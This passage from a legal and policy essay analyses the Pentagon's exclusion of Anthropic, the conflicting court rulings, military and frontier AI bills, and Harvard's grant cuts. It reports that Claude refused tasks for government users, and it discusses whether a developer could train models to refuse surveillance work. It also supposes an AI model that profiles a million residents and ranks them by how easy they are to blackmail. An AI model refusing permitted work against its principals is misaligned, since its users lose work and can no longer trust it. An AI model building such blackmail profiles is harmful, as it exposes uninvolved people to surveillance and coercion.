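In a footnote, FIRE called even the end of Anthropic's own Pentagon contract "highly suspect" because of the officials' motive. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation thought the Pentagon could lawfully have ended it. FIRE is right that a bad motive can make an otherwise lawful termination unconstitutional, but the facts here favour the foundation. Before Anthropic publicly refused, Hegseth had already ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language, so the company would probably have lost its contract even if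 it had said nothing publicly.

Under this rule, officials who drop an outspoken supplier may have to defend the decision in court, and a cautious official may keep a mediocre contractor to avoid a lawsuit. Agencies can reduce that risk by recording a supplier's failings when they happen and treating quiet suppliers the same way.

### When a supplier really is unreliable

This position does not force the military to keep using software it has reason to distrust. Officials can stop using the software immediately, test it, and exclude it from other contractors' sensitive work if they follow the statute, which allows for emergencies. They need evidence of a danger, however, and TechNet pointed out that Michael had told the court the Pentagon was still assessing whether Anthropic's models contained hidden technical flaws, even though it had already designated the company.

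The case is harder when the evidence against a supplier is its own stated objections, but the First Amendment does not require officials to ignore them. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a defendant's speech to prove motive or intent. Officials could likewise cite Amodei's statements as a reason to keep Claude out of weapons systems, but not as a reason to keep it out of civilian offices.

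This rule gives little protection to companies that depend on government contracts. A start-up that sells only to the Air Force can be ruined when a contract ends, even if every official behaves properly. *Umbehr* helps if officials ended the contract because the company criticised them, but not if they ended it because the company refused a term they demand of everyone. A developer can therefore keep a safety commitment that the government dislikes only if it can afford to lose the government as a customer.

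## A third view: Congress should set the rules

The government and Anthropic's defenders argue mainly about what officials may do to a company that refuses them, which leaves open whether the military should be able to use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some legal scholars, legislators and AI policy groups think Congress should decide that question, rather than a defence secretary or a chief executive.

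Rozenshtein (2026) set out this view in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, a week before Hegseth's deadline. He agreed that Anthropic may sell on its own terms and thought that designating it would be disproportionate. But he did not want suppliers to govern the military, just as he would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly. He asked readers who distrust President Trump to imagine a different president in 2029 whose AI supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thought that president should be able to drop the supplier.

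Rozenshtein also argued that Anthropic's refusal could not restrain the government, which would get the same capability from someone else. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief swore in a June court filing that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in the Maven platform behind strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and would still apply under the next president.

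Contracts are also easy to change. OpenAI amended key terms of its Pentagon deal after a public backlash and announced the changes on social media, Lawfare reported. In ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Daniel Castro also asked who should set the limits. The privacy lawyer Alan Raul called for a national policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026).

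Emil Michael also invoked Congress's authority. He called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and said no company could impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Lawfare. He treated anything Congress had not forbidden as permitted. Rozenshtein answers that Congress never considered the question, because it wrote the surveillance laws long before AI could monitor millions of people at once.

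Congress could most help a developer in Anthropic's position by banning the uses the developer objects to. The developer could then sign an "all lawful uses" clause without agreeing to those uses.

### What present law leaves open

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" still lacks a clear definition. An officer who sends a swarm of drones into an area and lets them choose their targets might satisfy that standard.

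On a Lawfare podcast in March, Rozenshtein warned that OpenAI might be relying in good faith on guidelines that the Pentagon could change. On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

Another gap is in federal surveillance law, which restricts what phone and internet companies may hand to the government but does not clearly restrict what agencies may buy from data brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data without warrants, and that its staff had received permission to search the American records only five times in two and a half years. In 2024 the House passed a bill requiring a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

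Suppose a Pentagon counterintelligence office wants to find people near a naval shipyard whom foreign spies might recruit. It buys location, browsing and financial data on the million adults who live within commuting distance. It then has an AI model write a file on each person, covering where they sleep, which clinics they visit and how much they owe. The model also ranks them by how easily someone could blackmail them.

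The office's lawyers could plausibly approve this. Catching spies is part of the department's job, nobody has tapped a phone, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether buying the data requires a warrant. A judge might disagree, but the residents are unlikely to find out and sue. The office would still hold intimate files on a million Americans whom nobody suspected of anything, which is the kind of mass surveillance that worried Anthropic.

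Congress might reasonably allow narrower monitoring, for example only of shipyard workers who agreed to it when they got their security clearances. Rozenshtein noted that intelligence agencies may need AI to find real threats in publicly available information. An AI company's usage policy is a crude way to weigh that need against privacy.

### The military AI bills

Senators introduced at least six bills on military AI in 2026.

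| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans three uses of AI, with a waiver for some autonomous weapons |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | An accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements; protection for whistleblowers |
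| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Audits, monitoring and human review of uncertain outputs |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Operators who understand the weapon's context; records of targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | Study of how AI affects troops' skills |

Cotton is the only Republican among the sponsors. The bills' best route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June, and Republicans supported including text drawn largely from the Coons–Reed bill. That text would ban the same three uses of AI as Slotkin's bill: launching nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The committee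 left out a provision in Slotkin's bill that would let the Secretary of Defense waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made no more errors than a trained person.

These bans cover the same subjects as Anthropic's two limits but are looser. The Senate text keeps the word "appropriate", although it adds that operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it. A weapon that chose its own targets while an operator supervised it could therefore comply with the text and still break Anthropic's limit. Liang found the text's protection against domestic surveillance less specific than that in the other Democratic proposals. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

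AI that recommends targets to a person would also remain legal. Just Security asked whether an operator who must quickly check hundreds of recommendations can really exercise judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, published a letter proposing that a person approve every target, with enough time and information to evaluate it.

The House version is weaker. It would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and set up a programme for reporting AI failures, but would leave most of the substance to officials. The House passed it by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a motion to begin debate in the Senate had failed because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the level of spending. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,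 2026) reported that lawmakers were still arguing at the start of December over what the final bill should contain.

The six Senate bills address how the Pentagon may use AI but not how it may treat a supplier that refuses its demands. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, wrote that lawmakers were also advancing "supply chain risk frameworks", but a new framework would not necessarily narrow the existing powers. To prevent another designation like Anthropic's, Congress could define "adversary" in Section 3252 and bar officials from using Section 3252 or Section 4713 over a disclosed contract term. Section 4713 expires in 2033, so Congress will have to decide by then whether to renew it.

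Lawmakers have shown some interest in the problem of government coercion. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a June discussion draft of the act would order a study of jawboning of AI companies. In March, less than three weeks after Hegseth designated Anthropic, the White House itself asked Congress to stop the government from "coercing technology providers" to alter AI-generated content, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). That wording concerns what a model produces, so it might not protect a company's usage policy.

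### Three proposals for frontier AI

Other bills deal with the dangers of the most capable models, whoever uses them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
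|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Audits and reporting, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block a release |
| Status in early December | Introduced in July; rewrite under way | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

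Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan but has not formally joined the new version. SAFE is therefore the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

These bills could turn some voluntary safety commitments into legal duties. The Pentagon could not negotiate away a safeguard that a statute required, unless the statute exempted military models. But only a contract would protect any limit a developer set beyond what the law required.

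### A slow Congress and a likely veto

Congress may not act in time. The House Science Committee cleared eleven AI bills in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must start again. Even if SAFE became law, most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

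After the midterm elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, still short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation and backed a voluntary agreement that he called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The defence bill is a more promising route because presidents rarely veto it.

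*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive branch deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Delay in Congress would then hold back the executive branch instead of leaving it free to act. The same delay could keep a useful tool from troops who needed it, so Congress would need to define those functions narrowly.

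### Laws that remove safeguards

Rozenshtein pointed out that Congress could decide what companies must and must not build into AI for the government. It could therefore forbid the two limits. A law requiring every supplier to accept "any lawful use" would resemble the military recruiting law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2006, so it would be harder to challenge than Hegseth's posts. A developer that kept its limits would have to give up government work.

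Congress has already come close to removing safeguards while adding others. The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of that provision. The July FRONTIER Act would also have barred some new state rules. Under Trahan's November summary, stronger state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The change shows that public drafting can correct a mistake, which is much harder to do in private contract talks.

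### Keeping a regulator from punishing critics

A Commerce Secretary with power over AI releases could use it to punish a developer that had criticised the president. Delaying a release might be enough to hurt the developer, especially if a rival was about to launch, just as delaying approval of a merger can hurt a broadcaster. The executive branch already has some influence over releases, and Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise it.

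Fixed criteria limit who officials can target. The July FRONTIER Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and adds duties as their AI spending rises, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). An official cannot apply the law to a critic whose models fall below that threshold. But the threshold does not determine whether a covered model is safe, and a standard such as "unacceptably dangerous" gives officials wide discretion to act on a grudge.

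The FRONTIER Act would also license several competing organisations to do the checking. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach, wants them all to apply one public standard and thinks competition would improve their methods. A hostile official who wanted a bad report on a company would have to influence one of these organisations instead of writing the report directly. However, the government could revoke an organisation's licence, so officials might threaten it as Maria Vullo allegedly threatened the NRA's insurers.

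All three bills rely on the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. Congress could instead create a commission whose members serve fixed terms. But the Supreme Court has weakened Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal in recent years, so a commission might be less independent than it looked.

Narrow powers are harder to misuse, but officials may not be able to use them until it is too late. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom supported the bill but wanted officials to have more tools before a catastrophe was imminent. Each extra tool would also give officials another way to pressure a developer they disliked.

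A developer therefore needs to reach a judge quickly. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promised due process and "targeted emergency authority", but their value to a developer will depend on the deadlines. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures against Anthropic within a month, but the appeals court took more than six months to rule on the Section 4713 designation. A model held back that long could be out of date before its developer won. Congress could let officials halt a dangerous model immediately but have the order expire after a few weeks unless they persuaded a court to extend it.

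## Punished for speaking or for refusing? Two courts disagree

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress lets only the federal appeals court in Washington hear challenges to Section 4713 exclusions. On 9 March 2026 the company filed a petition there and also sued in California to challenge Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the Section 3252 designation.

The cases went differently from the start. On 26 March Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction that restored the situation that existed before the posts of 27 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later explained that the injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction during the appeal.

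On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. In refusing, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets its AI during a war. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao heard argument in May and ruled on 25 September, a month after Lin's final ruling. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined, and Henderson dissented.

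### Speech or refusal

The government told Lin that the dispute involved no speech, only a contract negotiation. She disagreed, relying on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public union's pay talks as a matter of great public concern. Anthropic had been discussing how far the government should go in using powerful AI, and she thought that was plainly a public question.

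Lin found evidence of motive in the officials' words. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. The private talks had been courteous and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon leave, so Lin concluded that the phrase referred to public pressure. The penalty was also announced on social media before officials had begun the required paperwork, and she saw little reason for this except to make an example of the company. Michael's complaint that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was further evidence.

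The government then had to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk. Lin pointed out that the two limits had applied for two years while officials cleared Anthropic for classified work and praised its models. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. The lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin inferred from this that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company.

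That last inference is weak. On 24 February Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it did not accept his terms, which suggests that it would have avoided the designation by accepting them. The lawyers' later argument damages their credibility, but it is little evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

Hegseth's ultimatum also supports the D.C. Circuit majority, which held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Anthropic had argued for AI safety measures for years without losing government work.

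But Lin was concerned mainly with more recent speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. That criticism is much harder to rule out as a motive, because it concerned the same two limits as the refusal and came at about the same time. Hegseth had said that other suppliers never raised these concerns, so there was no obvious company that had refused in private to compare with Anthropic.

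The courts also reviewed different penalties. Lin considered Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation together, as the government agreed she should. The refusal could not explain why a housing regulator had to give up Claude. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the department. The refusal explains that exclusion much better.

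This explains only part of the disagreement. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, in the same dispute, and Lin found the one she reviewed retaliatory too.

Because the penalties were so broad, Lin also denied the government the latitude it has as a customer under *Umbehr*. A customer can end a contract or decline to offer one, but she considered making a public example of a company to influence others an exercise of sovereign power. The government's lawyer conceded at the July hearing that the *Umbehr* test covers only starting or ending contracts. Lin applied the test anyway, in case she was wrong, and Anthropic still won because the penalties went far beyond any danger the government had identified.

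Neither court held that the Constitution protects the refusal itself. Lin protected what Anthropic said about its limits, both to officials and to the public. She accepted that the government would have had a defence if the company's contracting position alone had led to the penalties. Her First Amendment ruling would therefore give little help to a developer that silently keeps a safety commitment.

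### "An adversary" and "any person"

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Michael's memo had argued that Anthropic met this definition because its restrictive terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, and she did not think it applied to a company that openly states its terms. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly, even if the Pentagon then trusts it less.

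The corresponding words in Section 4713 are "any person" and "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile there too, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas replied that the word appears twice in the definition and does not consistently imply bad intent, according to National Law Review. He thought a supplier manipulates a product whenever it arranges, operates or controls it. He wrote that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to The Vanguard USA, which took the quotation from Anthropic's petition for rehearing.

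Under that reading, the case was easy because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He added that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

The statute's history gives the majority some support. When Congress wrote Section 4713 in 2018, it replaced the older law's "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". It also applied "maliciously" only to the introduction of unwanted functions. If Congress had wanted to reach only saboteurs, it could have kept the earlier wording.

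Every manufacturer arranges and controls the design of its own product. The requirement that the supplier act so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function is supposed to narrow the definition, but it ends with the same broad word, "manipulate." Every developer that trains a model to refuse any request, even one for instructions for making a biological weapon, would seem to meet the definition.

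The main remaining limit is that an agency head must find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Courts are least willing to second-guess officials on those judgments.

Henderson thought the majority had read the statute far too broadly. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk quoted her warning that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

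Her emphasis on openness is persuasive when the Pentagon itself is the buyer, because it can read the restrictions and buy something else. It is less persuasive when a contractor has put Claude inside another product, or when nobody can predict how the model will apply a general principle. But these problems could arise with any developer's model, and it is hard to believe that Congress meant to let officials designate every developer.

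Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objected that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, called the result troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that it left contractors less certain of their position.

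### A risk without access to the model

By the time the courts ruled, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could switch off or alter a model already in use. In Lin's view, almost nothing then distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers except the Pentagon's distrust. Any supplier could try to hide a flaw in its next version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and the department decides when to install it. The department had also been auditing the Claude models it already used, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found anything wrong.

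Katsas found the risk in how Anthropic trains its models. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company admits building restrictions into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users "[o]n more than one occasion". According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

Katsas's reasoning seems to contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, but Lin was describing models the Pentagon already had. His reasoning also applies to models Anthropic had yet to train. The company could in principle train a future Claude Gov to refuse surveillance work, and the Pentagon would have to catch this in testing, but this possibility is not evidence that Anthropic planned to do it. At least one of the known refusals, at the CDC, came from the commercial model.

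The judges also disagreed about an episode in which, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState, news reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Lin gave the episode little weight, partly because Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Katsas treated it as a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the operation, one that had left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

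An officer planning the next operation could reasonably share Katsas's view. Amodei's reassurance covered one past use, and he might have answered differently about another. But an executive's question shows uncertainty about the contract, not that the model itself would refuse.

Both courts accepted that judges should defer to the Pentagon on national security, but on different questions. Lin asked whether officials had any specific reason to suspect Anthropic of covert sabotage, and even with "maximum deference" she found none. The majority required only a reasonable fear that Claude might not do what the military wanted. Bloomberg Government reported that at the May hearing Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

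Lin accepted that Claude was a black box, but she thought this could not justify singling out Anthropic because every rival model is one too. The courts therefore reached opposite results in good part because of the statutes they applied. It is easy to show that a model trained to refuse some tasks might refuse others, but much harder to show that its maker is likely to commit sabotage.

Deference explains less of the disagreement about motive. A defence secretary knows more than a judge about what could go wrong in combat, but judges routinely decide whether an official's stated reason is the real one. Lin thought the Pentagon's stated reason was not the real one, partly because the Pentagon had first cited the risk of a shutdown during an operation and later the danger of updates.

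### Notice and harmless error

Anthropic knew before 27 February that the Pentagon disliked its terms and might designate it, but not that officials suspected it could disable Claude in the field. It learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin held that the Constitution required notice of that concern before the designation, because the company could easily have corrected the mistake.

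Lin saw no urgency that would excuse the delay. A flaw in a future model could not be an emergency, because the Pentagon decided whether to install that model. The government also could not claim that it had needed to protect secrets, since it filed its entire record on the public docket. Lin accepted that Section 3252 will often allow officials to act without warning, for example against a foreign company with no due process rights.

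The majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then let the company contest them. Hegseth had invoked Section 4713's exception for urgent cases. In early June, three months after the exclusion took effect, Anthropic received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration.

The courts also differed over mistakes in procedure. Lin found three under Section 3252:

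- Hegseth declared that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
- His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of milder measures that the statute requires.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, although Pentagon regulations give that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

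The government called these errors harmless. Lin replied that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the outcome, and that Hegseth might have changed his mind if properly informed. But the appeals court majority, considering procedural shortfalls under Section 4713, held that hearing from Anthropic beforehand "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to the petition quoted by The Vanguard USA.

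Later events partly support the majority, because the Pentagon kept the designation even after Anthropic had explained in court that it could not reach deployed models. But by then Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, and a hearing is most useful before an official has committed himself. If courts treat the lack of a hearing as harmless because the official would not have changed his mind, stubborn officials have less reason to hold one.

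The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's own decision about Hesai five weeks earlier, in which the court refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. The majority's best answer is that Section 4713 expressly provides for urgent cases, but that answer holds only if this case was urgent.

### What Anthropic lost in California

Lin ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Anthropic had cited procurement statutes only in passing. Lin relied on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could lawfully order agencies to drop a supplier for reasons unrelated to its speech.

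Anthropic had also argued that the agencies violated the Administrative Procedure Act by cutting it off. Lin agreed about nine of them, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Pentagon. She ruled against Anthropic on that claim for the Department of Health and Human Services, the Commerce Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. Those five still lost on free speech and due process. The Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and two others won on every claim because Anthropic had no evidence that they had taken part.

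The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for better reasons and leave it in force meanwhile. The D.C. Circuit had done this in Hesai's case, but only because the errors it found were all procedural. Lin thought the Section 3252 designation was wrong in substance, so she set it aside along with Hegseth's ban on contractors. She also decided to issue a permanent injunction, since setting those measures aside would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's order. The government asked for a seven-day pause, but she refused because it had shown no harm from five months under the preliminary injunction.

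Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier, decline to renew a contract with Anthropic or end one lawfully. It may not bring back the penalties that Lin found retaliatory, or impose new ones for the same reason. That limit will be hard to enforce, because an official who quietly lets a contract lapse leaves much less evidence of motive than one who announces the decision on X.

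### How both rulings can stand

Before the appeals court ruled, the government argued that Lin's decision could not help Anthropic there. Its lawyers said the designations were "distinct agency actions" under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The majority agreed that the rulings were compatible, because "adversary" implies hostile conduct and "any person" does not. Lin had no authority over the Section 4713 designation, and the appeals court was not reviewing her ruling.

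| Measure | Present position |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin's injunction stops the agencies she ruled against from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic | Set aside |
| Section 3252 designation | Set aside |
| Section 4713 designation | In force for Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon |

The surviving designation matters most to defence contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised them to keep treating it as an active requirement and to check carefully where they use Anthropic's products, directly or indirectly.

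The two readings of "supply chain risk" are compatible because the statutes differ, but the findings on motive still conflict. One court found that officials were punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the other that they were responding to its refusal. Both findings can remain binding in their own cases, but they have conflicting implications for other developers. Lin's finding suggests that a developer may criticise the Pentagon freely, while the majority's suggests that this freedom offers little protection if the developer has also refused a contract term, because officials can cite the refusal as their reason for acting.

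### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's protections, that the ruling conflicted with the court's own due process decisions, and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

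The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions for the full court to settle, Foretek reported. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" could affect almost any company that sells software to an agency. The government has a better argument that the facts are unusual, since few suppliers will both train restrictions into their products and refuse to drop related contract terms.

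In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the possible conflict with Hesai's case improve Anthropic's chances. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Even if the court grants the petition, the designation will stay in force during the new hearing unless the judges also suspend it, which they declined to do in April.

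The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, could still rule on the California case. The government has already appealed the preliminary injunction there, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced that injunction with a permanent one, which the government would ordinarily need a new appeal to challenge. National Law Review reported in October that nothing further had happened in the California case. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agreed with Lin about motive while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the dispute.

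## Universities: does civil rights enforcement justify cutting research money?

Officials never accused Anthropic of breaking a law. They had a stronger complaint against the universities, which they accused of breaking Title VI, the civil rights law that covers federally funded programmes. Both sides in Harvard's case agreed that Title VI protects Jewish students from harassment, and several universities that lost grants had admitted failing those students.

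### What the universities got wrong

Justice Department lawyers gave their fullest account of Harvard's failures in the United States' *Complaint* (2026). After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, they wrote, demonstrators disrupted classes and Jewish students hid their skullcaps under baseball caps. Prosecutors charged two graduate students over an assault on an Israeli student who was filming a protest, and Harvard later awarded one of the two a $65,000 fellowship. When students occupied a university building that November, one dean brought them burritos and another gave them candy. The lawyers also alleged that Harvard enforced its protest rules for everyone except Jews and Israelis. If so, Harvard itself discriminated, which is worse than failing to control its students.

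Harvard conceded much of this in April 2025, when its own task force published a report describing an "alienating and hostile atmosphere" for many Jewish and Israeli students. Columbia's task force had called the problems there "serious and pervasive" in 2024. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), protesters kept Jewish students out of parts of the campus in 2024, and the university later paid more than $6 million to settle a lawsuit about it.

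Officials' second ground against Harvard concerned admissions. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the university's use of race in admitting students violated Title VI. In its *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, the government says it needs Harvard's records to check whether the university has stopped.

### What Title VI requires

An agency can enforce Title VI by cutting funds or by "any other means authorized by law", such as a lawsuit. Either way, the agency must first tell the institution what it did wrong and determine that the institution will not comply voluntarily. Only a cut in funds also requires a hearing, a formal finding and a report to Congress. The cut can apply only to the programme at fault, so harassment in a law school's student lounge would not ordinarily justify stopping a cancer study at the medical school.

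A federal appeals court explained in *Board of Public Instruction v. Finch* (1969) that Congress added these limits to keep officials from using the power as a punishment. The government now objects that the limits give a university accused of discrimination more protection than one that loses a grant for some other policy reason. That is true, but an accusation of discrimination damages a university's reputation more than a change in research priorities does, which is a reason to make officials prove it first.

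### The demands on Harvard

On 31 March 2025 a federal task force on antisemitism announced a review of $8.7 billion in funding to Harvard. Two letters of demands followed on 3 and 11 April, which Judge Allison Burroughs described in her ruling (Burroughs, *Memorandum and Order*, 2025). Officials wanted an outside auditor to check every department for "viewpoint diversity". Wherever a department fell short, Harvard would have to hire and admit a "critical mass" of new people. It would also have to close all its diversity programmes and reduce the power of students and untenured staff. Federal audits would continue until at least the end of 2028. In a separate "menu" of demands, officials asked for a first claim on all of Harvard's assets as security.

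Harvard's president, Alan Garber, refused on 14 April. The university remained willing to discuss antisemitism, but he wrote that no government should dictate what a private university teaches or whom it admits and hires. Within hours the task force froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts, citing "Harvard's statement today". On 5 May the Education Secretary, Linda McMahon, told Harvard it would get no new grants.

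Agencies then began ending the grants they had frozen, using a template letter from the General Services Administration. Harvard received notices for more than 950 projects, on subjects such as tuberculosis, Lou Gehrig's disease and astronauts' exposure to radiation. None of the termination letters identified a specific antisemitic incident. The contracting director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, urged his superiors to spare a project on detecting biological threats, on which Harvard was the "top performing team". His staff kept asking Harvard for samples after the grant had officially ended, and DARPA paid for them.

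President Trump posted on 2 May that the government would take away Harvard's tax exemption. In October 2026 that was still only a threat, according to KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026), an Associated Press story. On 22 May, the Department of Homeland Security revoked Harvard's certification to enrol foreign students, but Burroughs blocked the revocation the next day. In June she also blocked Trump's proclamation barring new foreign students from entering the country to attend Harvard.

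Harvard had 6,749 foreign students that autumn, slightly more than the year before, according to Harvard Magazine's *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas*. Fast court orders seem to have prevented most of the damage to foreign enrollment, but the laboratories waited much longer for relief.

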